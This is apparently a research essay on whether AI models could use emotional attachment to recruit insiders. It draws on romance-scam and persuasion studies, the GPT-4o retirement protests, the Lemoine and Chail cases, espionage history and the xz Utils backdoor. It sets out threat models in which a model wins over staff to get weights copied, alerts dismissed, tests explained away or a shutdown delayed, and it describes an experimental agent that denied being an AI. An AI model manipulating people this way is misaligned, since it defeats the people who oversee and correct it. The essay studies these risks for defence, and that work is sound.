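Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months before steering them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to do it. They then tested whether a language model could do the befriending.

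Thirty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, enrolled in the test, and 22 finished it. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, believing both were human. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typos, paused before replying and denied being an AI. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

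About ten volunteers (46 percent) installed the AI's app, and about four (18 percent) installed the human's. The volunteers also trusted the AI more. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance. Most volunteers sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", one of them said after the researchers revealed that the friend was an AI.

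This experiment comes closest to the engineer's situation because the partners spent several days deliberately building a relationship before making a request. It is still weak evidence that the relationship produced the compliance. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners did this as part of their ordinary work and may have put in less effort than an AI, which doesn't tire. Every request came from a partner who had already befriended the volunteer, so we can't tell how many people would have installed the app for a stranger. The volunteers also thought they were helping a person, whereas the engineer knows her assistant is an AI.

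Real romance-baiting scams show that relationships conducted almost entirely by text can lead people to hand over large sums. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Gressel and colleagues describe. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. But humans still ran the relationships, and senior staff took over to extract the money, a stage that insiders considered too important to automate.

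The victims' losses are also poor evidence of loyalty. A victim who sends money to a fake trading platform has usually seen fake profits there and expects to get rich. She trusts the scammer's word, but she does not mean to sacrifice anything for the scammer's sake. Similarly, the engineer could go along with the transfer out of trust alone if her assistant falsely told her that a colleague had already checked it, but she would have to be loyal to the assistant to go along with a transfer she knew broke the rules.

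### Whether facts matter more than friendship

Research on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that a bond adds much influence. In the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved agreement with a policy by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

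Tailoring the conversation to the individual helped much less. The researchers tried several methods, which together added an average of 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point. The tested strategy most like the way friends talk was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences and listens without judging. An instruction to use it did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

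Human persuaders didn't gain much from rapport either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were better at changing political opinions than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or reflective listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

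Two differences are good reasons not to extend these results to the engineer. First, the personalised models in the 2025 study had data about a stranger, such as age, party and current opinion. They had no shared past with the person, and the person had no feelings about them. Second, people often know little about a policy, so new facts can change their minds about it. The engineer already knows the relevant fact about the transfer, that it skips the usual checks, and more information would probably make her more reluctant.

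Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after a conversation of about seven minutes. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the combinations of model and prompt that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Across 15 combinations in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero, at 0.05.

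In the second experiment, arguing from information about the issue also lost its advantage. Instructing the model to do this was the least effective of eight strategies at producing signatures, at 16.2 points. The best result, 23.7 points, came from letting the model mix all the strategies, including stirring emotion and building up from small commitments to larger ones. The model changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who had. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation.

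This distinction matters for the engineer because, after eight months, she is more like a supporter than a sceptic. Her assistant would only have to get her to act on a feeling she already has, not convince her that it deserves help. This is only an analogy, because signing a lawful petition for a cause one believes in involves none of the fear that comes with breaking a rule at work, and that fear may be what stops most people.

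Getting people to give money is a slightly harder test of persuasion than getting a signature. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another pound, and neither conversation had any detectable effect on what they donated. Hackenburg and colleagues note that everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The fading may matter less for an assistant that talks to the engineer every day, because it can choose when to ask, but whether repeated conversations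 sustain such effects is still an open question.

### Campaigning to keep a model

Experiments cannot ethically go much further than this, so evidence about acts that demand more of people comes from what they have done outside experiments. The largest case is the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. In February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT despite the continuing campaign.

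*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend or a safe haven, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Many people were angry that the company had taken away a choice they had paid for, and posts about lost choice were associated with demands for users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users defended GPT-4o for the relationships they had formed with it, but they also complained about inadequate replacements and how OpenAI had handled the change.

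The campaign shows that attachment can help mobilise people against a developer's decision to shut a model down, and the developer gave way the first time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that this is a safety concern in itself, since a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But the users' actions were ordinary consumer protest. Posting took some time and perhaps caused them some embarrassment, and customers have long campaigned for discontinued products that could not talk to them.

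GPT-4o's own role is harder to establish. Its manner clearly mattered, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. But Lai and Wu studied public posts, so they could not tell whether the model privately encouraged anyone to defend it. Users also had their own reasons, such as loneliness or a work routine that used the model. The sample is very selective too. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post under that hashtag.

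None of this required access to OpenAI's systems. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who, by contrast, wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. One post is weak evidence about the rest of the staff, but it shows that users can be strongly attached to a model while people who run it are hostile to it.

### Costlier acts by a few people

Some users have done more sustained work for a chatbot. In a 2025 essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez collected cases from Reddit in which users believed that a chatbot's persona, usually GPT-4o's, had awakened. Some of these users posted the persona's manifestos, argued for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez called this parasitic because the work seemed to help the persona spread while doing the user little good.

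The cases show that a few people will publicly act as messengers for a chatbot without pay, but not that any model was pursuing a plan. A user who asks a chatbot about its hidden self will get text that suits the question, and if he gives the most dramatic answers more attention, the conversation can gradually move far from where it started. Lopez also observed that many of the people affected seemed to have used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a history of mental illness, or were already interested in mysticism. Because the cases came from a search for striking examples, they don't show how many similar conversations had no such effect.

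An account from early 2023 comes closer to the idea of an AI winning over its guards. A software engineer who had followed AI safety for years, and who thought of language models as glorified autocomplete, set up a romantic character on a chatbot site and fell in love with it after many hours of conversation over several days. The character asked whether it was ethical to keep it confined for his entertainment, and returned to the subject when he avoided it. He could not have freed it because he had no access to the underlying model, but he began planning to train another model on their conversations so that the character, which he now thought of as "she", could live on with a better memory. He wrote that he might have been unable to resist letting it out if it had been a truly advanced AI.

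He never carried out the plan. When he restarted the chat, the character boasted about manipulating people, and this ended its hold on him. The account is therefore evidence that technical knowledge is poor protection against attachment, and that attachment can produce an intention to help an AI. His own view of whether he would have acted on that intention is a guess. He also did much to shape the character he became attached to. He wrote its description, which called it an advanced AI and an ideal girlfriend, and he regenerated disappointing replies until he got one he liked. He published the story because he found it so surprising, so it is a poor guide to how often such things happen.

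In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, acted on behalf of LaMDA, a conversational model he had tested for offensive language and concluded was sentient. After managers rejected his claim, he brought in a lawyer to represent the model, which he said had asked for one, and published a transcript of his conversations with it. Google suspended him and then dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

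Lemoine's case is the clearest known example of an insider at an AI company who broke rules for the sake of a model and suffered serious personal consequences, which counts as loyalty by the definition used here. His loyalty seems to have come from moral conviction at least as much as from affection. In the transcript, LaMDA produced text describing a deep fear of being switched off, and someone who believes such a statement may feel a duty to respond whether or not he enjoys the model's company. Lemoine also had strong religious views about souls, and said he based his judgement about LaMDA on them. During the conversation, he suggested to the model that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and a model trained to continue a conversation plausibly is likely to agree with such a suggestion.

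Lemoine's case is a limited warning. He acted openly, and he released words rather than the model itself. Other Google staff had also talked to LaMDA, and none became known for a similar campaign. Still, the case suggests that the engineer might help the assistant even if she didn't feel close to it. She might approve the transfer because she thought leaving the model where it was would be cruel. The British trial found that a month with a warm model made people slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious, so relationship-forming skill could strengthen this motive too.

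The most extreme case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle at age 19 on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. It said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin, and it called the idea wise when he described his purpose. He believed they would be united after his death. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years.

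Sarai's replies encouraged Chail when he was planning a murder and may have strengthened his resolve, but they did not give him the idea. He wanted revenge for the massacre that British troops carried out at Amritsar in 1919, and earlier in 2021 he had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. He was also mentally ill, and the judge found that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic. Chail was not serving any aim of the chatbot's own. It agreed with his plan, much as it would have agreed with a harmless one. The case is therefore evidence that an agreeable companion can be dangerous for someone who already means harm, but only weak evidence that a companion could get a person to adopt its goals. Cases known from court records also exclude users who described violent plans to a chatbot and then dropped them.

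### Affection and obedience

A serious objection to the idea that AI models could turn attachment into dangerous acts is that affection rarely leads to obedience. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, most people who answered the companion's pleading repeated that they were leaving. Many #keep4o users grieved for a model in public, but their campaign consisted of posts and petitions. Lemoine and Chail did act in ways that had serious consequences for them, but each was following convictions that he had brought with him or reached largely by himself. No case described here involves a mentally healthy person who knowingly committed a serious offence because an AI they were fond of had asked them to.

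That last point offers limited reassurance, because few chatbots have ever made such a request. The apps in the farewell audit were designed to keep people online. GPT-4o was a commercial assistant, and Sarai mostly agreed with what Chail told it. These cases show what happens when nobody tries to exploit attachment, or when a company exploits it for a few more minutes of use. On present evidence, a model that tried to get someone to do one particular thing might do considerably better, or people might refuse at the same point.

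The usual reply to the objection is that an adversary needs only a few unusually devoted people and can search for them patiently. Romance-baiting operators already do this. According to Gressel and colleagues, they contact many people and drop those who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts, so that they spend weeks only on the most promising. An AI could sort far more people at once. It could also ask for small favours first and see who agrees, although in the petition experiments, building up from small commitments worked only about as well as the other strategies.

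The comparison with fraud is limited because a scammer can choose from millions of people, and almost anyone with savings will do. Someone who wants a particular company's most capable model has to persuade one of the few people who can approve the transfer, and those people may be wary, contented or not very interested in talking to an assistant about their lives. A scammer also loses little when a target becomes suspicious and stops replying, whereas an engineer who becomes suspicious can report the request, and her company can then read everything the assistant has said to her colleagues.

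## How human insiders are recruited, and what an AI would change

Intelligence services have long faced this harder version of the scammer's problem. Most of their targets have been trained to watch for strangers who take an interest in their work, yet some agree to help anyway, knowing they risk prison. The history of espionage, and to a lesser extent of fraud, is therefore the best evidence on how relationships lead insiders to act for someone else.

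### Why people agree to spy

In espionage, an agent is the person who hands over secrets, and a case officer is the professional who recruits and looks after them. Officers commonly explain an agent's motives with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise, which usually means blackmail) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States.

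Randy Burkett argues in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that MICE is too crude. It focuses officers on weaknesses, and an officer who sees nothing else may misjudge the person. Someone who spies from conviction can resent being treated as hired help. Coerced agents tend to be angry and do just enough to avoid punishment. A grudge or a flattered ego may start someone spying, but Burkett doubts that it will keep him at it for decades.

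His alternative, RASCLS, borrows six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation (people feel obliged to return favours), authority (they defer to those who seem powerful or expert), scarcity (they value what may soon be gone), commitment and consistency (they try to stick to what they have already agreed to), liking (they say yes more readily to people they like) and social proof (they are guided by what others do). Unlike MICE, which lists things an agent might want, RASCLS describes habits that nearly everyone has.

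Relationship-forming skill works mainly through liking. Burkett's ideal agent believes that the case officer is one of the few people, or the only one, who "truly understands him". In the British trial, making people feel understood was also one of a warm model's larger effects.

Money, fear and pride all played a part in the recruitment of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, and so did a KGB officer who seemed to be on his side. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, planning to sell some information once for $50,000. Burkett recounts that the KGB officer who dealt with him insisted that his only concern was Ames's safety, and asked who might be able to inform on Ames. Ames wrote down the names of virtually all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. He later explained that he had wanted the money as proof that he "was not a failure".

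Burkett says RASCLS rests on decades of experiments, but the ones he describes concern small requests. In one of his illustrations, Cialdini buys two chocolate bars he didn't want from a Boy Scout. Burkett also matched famous spy cases to the principles afterwards, and he doesn't report how often the liking principle failed.

### What motivated American spies

The best source for counts of spies' motives is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Researchers used public sources to judge each person's main motive and any lesser ones. The table gives numbers of people, and anyone with several motives appears in more than one row of the last three columns.

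| Motive | Main motive, 1990–2015 (67 people) | Any part, 1947–79 (68 people) | Any part, 1980–89 (74 people) | Any part, 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 24 | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 10 | 17 | 22 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 1 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Thrills | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Coercion | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

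A person with divided loyalties puts another country or cause before the United States. Since 1990, divided loyalties have been the main motive almost as often as money. Herbig attributes the rise partly to easier contact with other countries and to more people with foreign ties holding sensitive jobs. Her later cases also include more kinds of offence, such as leaks and breaches of export controls, so the periods are not strictly comparable.

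Disgruntlement means feeling betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually about treatment at work. It was a motive for 20 of the 67 recent offenders, but the only motive for just two of them. A grievance seems to make people open to spying more often than it drives them to it.

The motive closest to the engineer's case is ingratiation, the wish to win the favour of a relative, a friend or a handler (the officer who looks after an agent). It played a part in a third of the recent cases, up from about one in eleven in the earliest period, but was the main motive for only seven people. This suggests that a relationship usually strengthens another motive and is seldom enough by itself.

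Most spies also volunteered. Of the 66 recent offenders whose start in spying Herbig could classify, 39 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11. A relationship can still matter after someone volunteers. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, offered himself to Moscow and passed it secrets on and off for years. He refused to meet his handlers and dealt with them through letters and packages left at hidden sites. When they failed to answer him in 2000, he wrote, "It's been a long time my dear friends, a long and lonely time". He had formed a strong bond with people he didn't know, almost entirely in writing, but only after he started spying.

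Many offenders described what they did as helping. Herbig compares this with research on fraud, which finds that people like to help those they identify with and don't see their conduct as unethical while they are helping. The engineer might likewise think of the file transfer as a kindness and hardly as a breach.

These figures describe people who were caught, and they can't show how likely a bond is to turn someone into a spy. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' theorem:

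P(spy | bond) = P(bond | spy) × P(spy) / P(bond)

Herbig's counts help estimate the first term on the right, the share of spies who had a bond with someone they wanted to please. The second term is tiny, since she found 67 offenders over 26 years in a country where millions of people hold security clearances. Nearly all of them have friends they would like to please, and they don't spy. A bond that a skilled recruiter has deliberately built is rarer and probably more dangerous, but intelligence services do not publish how many people they befriended but failed to recruit.

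### The Romeo agents and the xz Utils backdoor

During the Cold War, East Germany's foreign intelligence service sent men to court single women who worked in West German ministries and at NATO. The press called these men Romeos. West German courts convicted dozens of women who had passed secrets to them. One of the most damaging agents was Gabriele Gast, who fell in love with an East German while researching her doctorate there in 1968. She later joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service and spied on it until her arrest in 1990. Romance was probably not her only reason for spying so long. Markus Wolf, who ran the East German service for more than thirty years, met her several times, and she seems to have valued his respect.

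Some of the women did not know whom they were helping. In his memoirs, Wolf describes an interpreter at a NATO headquarters whose lover posed as a Danish journalist. She agreed to pass him documents because he told her they were going to Denmark, a NATO ally. When she wanted to confess to a priest, the service supplied a fake one. Her affection made her willing to help, but she also had to believe that helping was harmless. Like the romance-baiting victims, she is therefore only partly an example of loyalty. The Romeos also offered the prospect of marriage and a shared life. Their failures are much less well known than their successes.

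Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a free data-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, in his spare time. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next year, other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan the power to change and release the code, though there was no romance between them and they apparently never met.

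In February 2024, after about two years of mostly genuine work, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden entrance that would have let its makers run commands on other people's machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He exposed the backdoor in late March, before it reached most Linux users. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

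Collin broke no rule and betrayed nobody. He gave Jia Tan the access that helpful colleagues normally get, so the attacker became the insider. An AI could do what Jia Tan did, because the job consisted of writing good code and polite messages. The case is good evidence that patient work can earn trust from someone who never sees the worker, but it doesn't show whether Collin would have knowingly done something wrong for Jia Tan.

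### A human recruiter and an AI compared

*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, considers how AI might take on a case officer's work. It discusses persuasive dialogue, emotional intelligence and digital personas. Such interest makes misuse more plausible, though it isn't evidence that an AI has recruited anyone.

An AI's clearest advantage is cost. Burkett writes that for every hour a case officer spends on the street, many more go on reports and preparation. An ordinary chatbot subscription costs roughly $20 a month, so eight months of conversation with the engineer would cost about $160. A service that waits two years for a human operation has to pay salaries throughout, while an AI can, at little cost, keep being pleasant to someone who may never be useful. However, the AI's developer may replace the model before the relationship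 becomes useful.

An AI can also keep up thousands of relationships at once, but this helps less than it seems to. If each person it asks has a probability *p* of agreeing, and people decide independently, then among *N* people

P(at least one agrees) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that *p*, the chance that any one person agrees, is one in a thousand. Asking 10,000 people would almost certainly produce a recruit, but if only 50 people can approve the file transfer, the chance is about 5 percent. The risk of exposure is calculated the same way. If one person in ten would report such a request, the chance that at least one of the 50 reports it is over 99 percent. These probabilities are invented, but with so few targets an AI would do better to befriend all 50 and ask only one of them. Its success would then depend on how well it chose that person.

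Knowledge of the target therefore matters more than numbers. Case officers put much of their effort into finding people with access and working out what motivates them. An assistant that the engineer uses all day may learn what she can approve and how much she resents her manager without looking for either. A foreign service's own chatbot would lack this advantage because she would not yet have confided in it, but the service could gain the advantage by taking control of the assistant she already used. A misaligned model inside the company would have this information from the start, although the company could read its conversations.

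Human recruiters have the advantage of being physically present. Herbig describes a businessman, working for a Chinese handler, who won over a Pentagon weapons analyst with restaurant meals and trips to Las Vegas. The businessman paid for a look at a classified report by putting folded banknotes into the analyst's shirt pocket. An AI couldn't do any of this itself. Hanssen's letters, xz Utils and the romance-baiting scams show that text is sometimes enough, but the record doesn't show how often.

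Human recruiters, or at least their employers, also have the advantage of being able to pay. Money is still the most common motive, and a misaligned AI would usually have no funds of its own. That would not always prevent it from recruiting someone, though. Herbig found that 68 percent of offenders since 1990 received no payment. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid had been intercepted before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted for a country or cause and did not ask for money. An AI with nothing to offer would have to find someone in that last group. The cause could be the AI's own welfare, as it was for Lemoine.

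Spies also want protection. Herbig notes that they come to depend on their handlers for reassurance and safety, and Burkett attributes part of a case officer's influence to the powerful organisation behind him. A government can promise an agent escape and a new life abroad. An AI could promise an engineer the same, but the engineer would have reason to doubt that it could keep the promise.

An AI that is known to be a machine starts at a disadvantage in building closeness, but it also arouses less suspicion. The German students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. However, many employees with access to secrets have to report new foreign friends, whereas talking to the company's assistant is part of their job. An AI that passes itself off as human, as in the romance-baiting test, avoids the disadvantage, but it faces the suspicion a stranger would, and the target may find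 out that it is an AI.

A state can combine an AI with human recruiters. The AI could do the months of talking, and a person could step in when someone has to pay or meet the target, much as senior scammers take over to extract the money. The state would then have the AI's advantages without most of its weaknesses. A misaligned AI acting alone would have no cash or body, and its main asset would be that it was already inside the company and trusted. Judging by how people have recruited spies so far, recruiting an insider looks easier for a state misusing an AI than for a misaligned AI.

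### Delusion as a route to an insider

An AI might also influence an insider by making her mentally ill. *Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the US research organisation RAND, examines whether an adversary could use language models to deliberately cause or worsen delusions, either in large numbers of people or in chosen groups. The report calls the phenomenon AI-induced psychosis. According to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, RAND found 49 documented cases.

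HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* describes a leading theory of AI-induced psychosis, in which a model reinforces a vulnerable person's belief and the two then feed each other in a loop. Most, but not all, of the people in the reported cases already had mental health conditions. The article concludes that the evidence is too thin to establish how common the problem is or whether the AI caused it. In the near term, the effects will probably be limited and are unlikely to reach people in key national security roles. The greater concern is targeted manipulation of individuals, or what more advanced systems might do.

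This fits the record of espionage. A spy usually has to keep a job, keep a secret and follow instructions for years. Someone who is losing touch with reality will find all of that hard, and colleagues may notice. Delusions are also hard to steer, and Chail's companion encouraged a plan that he had brought to it. The engineer, however, would not have to keep up an act for years. If she came to believe that the model was a captive being that only she could rescue, a single approval might be enough. Vetting could keep some vulnerable people out of such a job, but people also fall ill after they are hired.

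### An alleged insider case at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They still have to prove the charge. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the complaint, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. The complaint accuses the engineer, who had no authority to use the room, of hiding it there.

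Prosecutors have not said what the recordings were for. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. They also argued that he was about to leave the country for good. His lawyers answered that he was weeks away from US citizenship and had bought his family's tickets to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation. A judge refused to release him to home confinement.

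No report ties the OpenAI bugging case to attachment to an AI, so it shows only that AI companies have to deal with insider cases. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see it as a reason to tighten controls on what employees can access. OpenAI said it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The company also used its own models to work out where the recorder had come from.

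## How a loyal insider could lead to theft, sabotage or loss of control

The harm a loyal insider can do depends on what her job lets her access. An employee who books the company's travel can't do much for an AI, even if she would break any rule for it, but the engineer can do a great deal because she can approve file transfers.

Loyalty could lead to severe harm in three ways. An outsider could use an AI to cultivate an employee, a misaligned model could win over staff at the company that runs it, or a large number of attached users could resist a shutdown or correction. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake et al., 2025) analyses how a misaligned model could manipulate its developer's staff and how the developer could argue that the risk is under control.

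### An outsider cultivates an employee

A rival company or an intelligence service would probably most want the weights of an AI developer's unreleased model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers without its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Few employees can copy the weights directly. More employees control who has access, maintain the machines that hold the weights, or work on the software that moves them. The outsider needs help from one of these people, or from someone whom one of them trusts enough to help without asking why.

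An employee who is willing to steal a model's weights may still fail. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a limit on how quickly data can leave the network gives the company time to notice. If the transfer needs a second person's approval, that person might refuse. The outsider who recruited the employee would need to recruit more people or also break into the company's systems to get past both safeguards, and each extra step adds a chance of discovery.

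Knowledge is harder to protect than files. An employee who knows how the company trains its models could reveal those methods in the same conversations in which she talks about her divorce, and no approval rule would stop her. The thief would still need skilled staff and a lot of computing power to use what she told him, so the harm would be slower and less certain than the harm from stolen weights.

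An outsider might instead want sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in a rival's model. The insider would have to be someone whose work colleagues do not recheck, and the flaw would have to survive all later testing. Theft is probably more valuable to most outsiders, and the long record of recruited spies makes it the most plausible route.

### A misaligned model wins over its own staff

A model that already runs inside the company might benefit from the help of employees in several roles. Engineers approve the code it writes, security staff read the alerts about it, researchers test it and interpret the results, and managers decide what it may do and when to retire it. Any of them could do it a favour that looks like ordinary professional judgement. A security analyst could close an alert as a false alarm, or a researcher could blame a worrying test result on a badly written question.

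Favours like these are harder to catch than an improper file transfer because the records show nothing unusual. The researcher may not feel disloyal either, if she sincerely believes that the model she has worked with every day for a year would never do what the test suggests. Her trust would then lead her to help the model as a loyal insider would, without knowingly breaking a rule.

One developer's assessment gives an idea of what such favours could lead to. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company examined whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model its own staff used heavily, might misuse its position inside an organisation. It chose six pathways to represent the danger:

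- doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding flaws in code that would help later misaligned models
- corrupting the data used to train later models
- copying itself out of the company and running on its own
- keeping an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company

Although none of the six consists of winning over staff, a loyal colleague could help with any of them. For example, Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, so it would have needed a technical flaw or a person's help to gain more access. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be higher than for its earlier models but still very low, partly because it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The assessment leaves out deliberate misuse, so it covers little of the risk from outsiders who cultivate employees.

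Models' lack of coherent goals is a major obstacle to this route. To win over the engineer, a model would have to keep the same hidden aim through hundreds of conversations and rely on records that the company stores and could delete. If a newer model replaced it, the newer one might not share the aim, a problem that a human spy doesn't face.

Closing one alert as a favour to the model would rarely cause a disaster. Loss of control would take a series of favours, ending either with a copy of the model that nobody could reach or with overseers who could no longer correct the model because they had stopped believing the evidence against it. Someone who did not work with the model could interrupt the series at any point by asking to see the original alerts and test results.

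### Many users resist a shutdown or correction

Users who want to keep a model can pressure the company not to shut it down by cancelling subscriptions, writing to newspapers and lobbying politicians, none of which requires access to any system. Unlike the other routes, which depend on very few strongly attached people, this one needs a great many, though their attachment can be moderate. A smaller group might be enough if it included investors, journalists or legislators.

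It is also the only route that has had something like a real test, in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. In a dispute over a dangerous model, unlike in that case, the company might have evidence it could not publish. Users would then have to decide whether to believe the company or a companion they had trusted for a year.

Switching a model off is technically quick. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had been acting against real people during a test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an alert about unusual network traffic led to the discovery. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour, but it was running an experiment and had no customers to object. A company with 100 million users might hesitate, especially if the evidence of danger was ambiguous.

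Most of the harm would come from delay in fixing or retiring the model. A model with a known fault might stay in service for a few more weeks, or the company might soften a correction that made the model colder. Delay becomes loss of control only if the model does something irreversible in the meantime, or if its supporters win it lasting protection, such as a law against retiring it. Models with public weights are an exception, because any user with enough computing power can keep a copy running whatever the developer decides.

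A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger an emergency halt, and by giving that decision to people who aren't responsible for sales. User protest would then have less influence. A government order would have much the same effect, unless the users had won over the government too.

### What a second approver is worth

A simple calculation shows why companies ask two people to approve sensitive actions, and when that helps less than they might expect. Every input below is an assumption chosen for illustration:

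- 200 people can approve a transfer of the model's weights.
- Each has a 0.1 percent chance of being won over in a given year.
- One person's being won over does not make it more or less likely for anyone else.

The formula used earlier for recruiting from a group of 50 gives the chance that at least one person is won over:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

For the chance of at least two, we also subtract the chance of exactly one:

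P(at least two) = 1 − 0.999^200 − (200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199) ≈ 1.7%

If one approval is enough, there is roughly a one in five chance that someone at the company would give it. Requiring a second approval cuts the risk to about a tenth of that. The risk falls much further if a loyal employee cannot choose the second approver. If software picked the second approver at random from everyone else, and each loyal employee risked only one request, the chance that a request would reach another loyal employee would be about 0.02 percent.

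These figures assume that honest approvers always refuse improper requests. A second signature adds very little protection if people give it without looking. If an honest approver approves one improper request in ten, because she is busy and trusts her colleague, the 1.7 percent doubles to about 3.4 percent. This is because a single loyal employee, by far the most common case, can now sometimes succeed alone.

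The assumption of independence may not hold if all 200 employees talk to the same model. The model's manner, arguments and hidden aims (if it has any) are the same in every conversation, so whatever wins over one employee may well work on others. The assumption would be reasonable if a different recruiter worked on each employee.

The table compares independent risks with two cases in which the employees' risks are linked. Each employee's overall risk is 0.1 percent in every row. In the moderately linked case, there is a 10 percent chance that the model has both the aim and a method that works, and if it does, it has a 1 percent chance of winning over each employee. In the strongly linked case, the chance that the model has both is 1 percent, but if it does, its chance of winning over each employee is 10 percent.

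| Assumption | At least one won over | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Moderately linked | 8.7% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Strongly linked | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

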